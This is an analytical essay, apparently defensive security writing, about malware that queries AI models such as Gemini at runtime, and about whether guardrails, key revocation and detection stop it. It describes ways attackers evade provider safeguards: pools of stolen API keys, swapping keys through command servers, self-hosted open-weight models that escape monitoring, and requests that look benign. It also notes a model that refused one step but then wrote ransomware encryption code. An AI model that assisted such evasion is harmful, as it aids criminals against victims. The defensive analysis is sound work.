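Nobody appears to have published a comparison between malware that calls a model and the same malware without one. A security company could run this comparison in an isolated laboratory and publish only the totals, so that criminals would learn nothing useful about the method.

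For CLOSEDQUORUM, the company would compare a version that follows the models' votes with one that follows a fixed order of actions, on the same set of test computers. It would measure how much each version stole before security software stopped it. For PROMPTFLUX, it would compare copies rewritten by a model with copies rewritten by an ordinary tool, and record how many of each still worked and how many a behavioural detector caught.

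RatHat would be the most informative case to test because it already contains both methods. Researchers could run it on a wide range of phones, in several languages, with the model switched off and then on. Suppose the ordinary automation worked on 85 phones out of 100 and adding the model made the malware work on another 10. The model would then have increased the number of vulnerable phones by about 12%, which would help criminals but would hardly be a new kind of threat. If the automation worked on only 20 phones and the model added another 70, ESET's claim about adapting to almost any device would look much stronger.

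The test would need a third version, for which developers used a model in advance to write routines for as many phones as they could, with the same time and money. The test should include some phones released after those routines were finished, because a model that reads the screen should have its biggest advantage on new devices. If the third version did about as well as the version that calls a model, even on the new phones, calling a model during the attack would be a convenience for the developers and not a new ability. If the third version failed on the new phones while the version that calls a model succeeded, Hutchins would have to concede that ordinary code can't always do the same work.

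## Does relying on a model make the malware easier to stop?

Malware that calls a model usually depends on a company that doesn't want its model used for attacks. PromptSpy can pin itself only if the phone can reach Google's servers, Google accepts its API key, Gemini doesn't refuse the request and the answer is correct. Each of these conditions gives someone a chance to interfere. Interference helps victims less if attackers can easily replace whatever is blocked, or if most of the malware works without the model.

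### Are guardrails holding criminals back?

ESET inferred that guardrails were slowing adoption because its researchers had seen no other Android malware of this kind. But there could be another reason. Hutchins argues on MalwareTech that criminals can rent better tools from each other for less. If he is right, most criminals have never tried to build malware around a model, so its guardrails can't have deterred them.

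ESET may also have missed some cases. Cleafy examined RatHat samples dating back to late 2025, so RatHat existed before ESET's July report, but it isn't clear whether those early versions already called Gemini.

We can't tell from the known samples how many criminals gave up, because a developer who kept getting refusals might have nothing worth uploading. But if refusals were the main obstacle, we would expect the developers who persisted to choose models that refuse less. Instead, PromptSpy, RatHat and PROMPTFLUX all use Gemini, and CLOSEDQUORUM can query four commercial models.

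The guardrails explanation is especially weak for PromptSpy, the program that prompted the explanation. Guardrails have to recognise a harmful request, and finding a button isn't harmful in itself. Infosecurity Magazine noted that RatHat, too, uses its model for "non-malicious actions". A company testing its own app could need the same help, as could a tool for people who can't use a touchscreen. The harm comes from a criminal controlling the phone, and a description of one screen doesn't show that.

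Refusals should work better when a request's purpose is obvious, as it often is with ransomware code, but even then they are unreliable. In the NYU experiment, the larger model refused to read private files and then wrote the code that encrypted them. Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* also mentions attackers getting past guardrails, though those attackers used AI tools directly.

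However, a provider can look for patterns across many requests, and it can disable an account even if the model hasn't refused any of them. Thousands of similar requests from different phones under one API key might look suspicious even if each one is harmless. Google says it protects Gemini by disabling malicious accounts, building safeguards into the model and using classifiers, which are programs that sort activity into likely abuse and normal use.

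### What happens when a key stops working

*Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* (2025), by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, calls this kind of malware "uniquely capable, adaptable, and yet also brittle". It is brittle because it could stop working if the model provider revokes the key the malware uses.

Revoking a key to an AI model would disrupt some of these programs much more than others. LAMEHUG gets its commands from the model, so without answers it would have nothing to run. CLOSEDQUORUM relies on models to choose its next action. The two Android programs, one of which was ESET's main example, would be affected least. PromptSpy would no longer be able to pin itself, but its operators control the phone through conventional software that doesn't need Gemini. RatHat calls Gemini only when its ordinary automation fails, so it would keep working on the phones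 its developers had prepared for.

Attackers can also prepare for losing a key. SentinelLABS counted 284 different Hugging Face keys across the LAMEHUG samples it examined, and said that having so many would keep the malware running if some were blocked. All of these keys had appeared in a 2023 leak of stolen credentials. The attackers evidently expected at least some of them to still work two years later, which would mean that neither their owners nor Hugging Face had cancelled them.

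PromptSpy's operators can send it a new key from their command-and-control server, so Google might have to revoke one key after another. But this makes the AI component depend on that server as well as on Google, and defenders have long experience of finding and blocking such servers. CLOSEDQUORUM is designed to work without a command-and-control server, so defenders have none to block. It depends instead on up to four AI companies, based in China, France and the United States, each of which could notice the malware and cut it off.

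Stolen keys are also for sale. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that Google found average prices for stolen access to services such as Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools had more than doubled during the year. Mitchell attributes this to rising demand. Providers may instead be closing stolen accounts faster, which would be better news, but we can't tell which from prices alone.

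The owner of a stolen key may notice the bill. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, criminals who use a business's account for heavy work can run up charges of $100,000 in minutes. But a program like PromptSpy, which sends a few short requests to one of Google's cheaper models, would probably cost too little for anyone to notice. QuietVault uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, so there is no attacker's account to close.

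### Visible connections and wrong answers

Malware that uses an online model has to connect to it, and a company can see or block that connection on its own network. But SentinelLABS points out that the traffic can blend in with legitimate use of the same service. Many phones and office computers contact Google's AI services all day, so blocking those services would stop legitimate requests along with PromptSpy's.

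The model may also give a wrong answer. PromptSpy stops trying to pin itself when Gemini reports success, so a false report of success would leave it unpinned. LAMEHUG ran its commands without checking them, and a faulty command might have collected nothing.

Victims can't count on such mistakes for protection, because faulty encryption can make files unrecoverable even after the victim pays. Unpredictable answers also give defenders more work, because the malware may behave differently in an analyst's lab than it did on the victim's computer.

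Providers can unintentionally break old malware by retiring the address it uses to reach a model. SentinelLABS found a Windows program that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote access. The program, which SentinelLABS named MalTerminal, contacted the model through an address that OpenAI had declared obsolete in early November 2023. The researchers concluded that MalTerminal probably dates from before then, which would make it older than LAMEHUG and perhaps the earliest known malware that calls a model. They found no sign that anyone had used it on a victim or tried to sell it.

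This supports Štefanko's point that such malware can fail when the provider changes something. Ordinary programs can also fail when Windows or Android changes, but new versions of AI models usually come out more often than those changes.

### What Google did

Google has published the most about cutting off malware that uses its model. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had disabled the "assets" behind PROMPTFLUX, in addition to the action Google announced against PromptSpy in May 2026. PROMPTFLUX was still in testing, so Google acted early but may not have prevented an attack.

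In February, Google (2026) said it had strengthened its security controls and its Gemini models against misuse. Mitchell reported that by September, Google was using what it had learned from several campaigns in its model safety systems.

Google has also acted against people who use Gemini directly. SiliconANGLE's September 2026 article *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an allegedly China-linked espionage group that wanted Gemini's help designing an automated break-in tool. The group got no further than trying to build it, and Google disabled the assets involved. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reported that Google also disabled assets tied to two groups that had used Gemini to research their targets.

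Outsiders can't easily judge how well any of this worked. "Assets" could mean API keys, user accounts or rented servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's account of PromptSpy doesn't give the date of the action, the number of requests before it or whether anyone came back with a new key. Google also has an interest in appearing to have its model under control. But there is little reason to doubt that it disabled something, since revoking a key is easy and leaving it active would help only the criminals.

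### Models that no company can switch off

None of this works against an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own equipment, because there is no provider to see the requests or close an account.

Some attackers already do something similar. SiliconANGLE reported that Google suspects another allegedly China-linked group, UNC6508, of running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, which kept commercial providers from monitoring its prompts. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* describes an attack tool that can use local models as well as outside services. In both cases the attackers use the model outside the victim's device, where they can choose the hardware.

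Running a model on a victim's phone is much harder. A model that can follow general instructions typically takes up gigabytes, and running it would drain the battery and slow the phone, which the owner might notice. The NYU team put PromptLock's model on a separate server, and the model that Android.Phantom runs on the phone itself does a much narrower task. This will probably get easier as phones improve and smaller models become more capable.

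An attacker can avoid the problem by running the model on a server that the malware contacts. But defenders can then try to find and block that server, much as they would with conventional malware. If the attacker runs the model on a hijacked cloud account, the account's owner or the cloud company can shut it down.

Malware that uses an open-weight model can still depend on a provider. LAMEHUG, for example, reached its open-weight model through Hugging Face, which could revoke keys just as Google can.

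### Searching for prompts and keys

Even when a model supplies the malicious commands, the malware file usually contains a prompt and a way to reach the model. SentinelLABS tested two ways of searching for these.

The researchers first searched a year of VirusTotal uploads for API keys, some of which have a recognisable format. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Almost all the files were harmless, and about half were Android apps. Developers had probably included many of the keys by mistake. The researchers then checked the files with the most keys first, because known malware had contained several, but this still took a lot of time.

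Searching for prompts worked better. The researchers extracted them from files, had a small model score them for malicious intent and read the highest-scoring ones. This turned up many hacking tools that nobody had reported, as well as software that used a model to control a phone's screen. SentinelLABS listed the phone software under "bot automation" in 2025, months before ESET found PromptSpy. Prompts make part of an analyst's work easier because they often describe in ordinary language what the developer wants.

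Searching for keys or prompts can't reliably separate malware from legitimate software. A key shows only that a program can contact a model, and both Gemini and a classifier may classify a prompt about screen layout as harmless.

Cisco Talos's tool CAIRN deals with this by sorting files into three tiers, as Help Net Security explains. A file enters the first tier if it contains any AI-related text. To reach the second, it must have a combination of traces suggesting that the program really uses a model, such as a prompt together with a provider's address and code that handles the replies. The third tier is for confirmed malware families. CAIRN also links files that share an uploader, an internet address or an AI provider, so one known sample can lead researchers to others. (It apparently has nothing to do with the attack tool of the same name mentioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous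 Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.)

CAIRN led Talos to CLOSEDQUORUM, whose public copy had placeholders instead of real API keys. A search for keys alone would probably have missed it. PromptSpy might not contain a key either, because it can receive one after installation.

These methods help researchers find new malware in large collections of files. They don't protect anybody until a security company turns the findings into a detection and sends it to customers' devices.

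### Does ordinary security software catch it?

Unit 42 reported that Palo Alto's products had blocked every AI-linked sample that attackers tried to deliver to customers, and that none of the samples needed a new kind of detection. For example, the most widespread sample, the fake recipe app, had a valid-looking digital signature that at first made it seem legitimate. Palo Alto's software flagged it because few other programs at the same organisation came from that signer and because its contents seemed to be compressed or encrypted. A sandbox test then confirmed that it was malicious.

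This is encouraging, but Unit 42 was evaluating its own company's work. It searched only for files that somebody had already connected with AI, so its list would omit any program that nobody had recognised as malicious, however many customers it had infected. In a fair test, an outside laboratory would choose samples that the company had never seen.

Unit 42's conclusion is also broader than its result supports. The company wrote that current defences stop AI-enabled malware whatever role AI played in making it, but it doesn't describe any of the 12 samples found on customers' devices as calling a model. The study therefore can't show how well the company's products would catch malware that does. Antivirus products reportedly missed PromptLock at first, which is a reason for caution.

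Zimperium, which sells security software for phones, and Unit 42 mostly agree that products should watch what a program does, although their conclusions sound like opposites. Discussing RatHat, Zimperium's researchers called traditional, signature-based controls "insufficient", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Unit 42 credits behavioural analysis and sandbox tests for its results.

### What providers could publish

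Google could test ESET's guardrails theory with its own records. It could publish how many requests Gemini answered and refused from each known malware program that has called it. If Gemini answered nearly all of PromptSpy's requests, guardrails did little to stop the program. A large number of failed attempts by developers who then gave up would support ESET's theory, although Google might struggle to recognise those attempts.

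To show whether revoking keys works, providers would need to publish how long each key was active and whether the same malware returned with another. Revocation would be only a nuisance to PromptSpy's operators if its requests resumed within a day under a new key, but would look much more effective if they never resumed. Security companies could also report whether infected phones kept sending stolen data after the model stopped responding. Both groups could publish totals without revealing any prompts.

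Independent researchers could check Štefanko's point about updates by running known samples in a closed laboratory against successive versions of a model and recording how often each sample still completed its task. If most samples failed after an update or two, criminals would have to keep repairing their malware, and the ordinary services that Hutchins describes would look even cheaper by comparison.

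### Protecting a phone

Phone owners can't revoke a criminal's API key, but they can protect themselves in other ways. The simplest is to get apps from Google Play, because PromptSpy and RatHat both depend on the victim installing an app from outside the official store. Bank customers can find the right app by following the link on their bank's official website. Neither PromptSpy nor RatHat is known to have spread through Google Play, though no store is perfectly safe. Android.Phantom reached users through updates to games in Xiaomi's store.

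The next protection is to refuse Accessibility access to unfamiliar apps. Screen readers and some other tools need it, but a video player, a browser or a supposed bank update should not. Android puts extra restrictions on this access for apps from outside the store. RatHat's installer gets around them, so an app isn't necessarily safe just because Android shows its request.

It also makes sense to leave Google Play Protect on. But RatHat can disable or remove other apps, including security apps, so stopping it before installation is much better than relying on a scanner afterwards.

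### Protecting an organisation

An organisation can start by listing which of its programs should contact AI services. The list makes unexpected connections easier to spot and helps security staff avoid wasting time on false alarms, such as those that legitimate coding tools set off at Sophos's customers. A browser contacting Gemini is normal, but a file that arrived by email as a document and then contacts Hugging Face, as LAMEHUG did, deserves immediate attention. An office where nobody develops software could block Hugging Face altogether.

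Organisations that use AI services should also protect their own keys. Google found that some password-stealing malware now looks for the settings files of AI coding tools, which may store keys as readable text, according to Mitchell. Companies can cap spending on each key and revoke any that an attacker might have seen.

Behavioural detection can catch attacks that such a list would miss. Sally Vincent, a researcher at the security company Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that monitoring can reveal unfamiliar tools, unusual access to data and sudden changes in activity, even when the attacker has a valid password. Exabeam sells this kind of monitoring, but Google's November report also found that attackers using AI agents were giving up stealth for speed and leaving plenty of traces. Google expected them to become stealthier.

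After testing Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute recommended regular security updates, strong access controls, secure settings and thorough logging, as quoted on MalwareTech. A company with limited money should probably do these first, since they also protect against the far more common attacks that don't involve a model.
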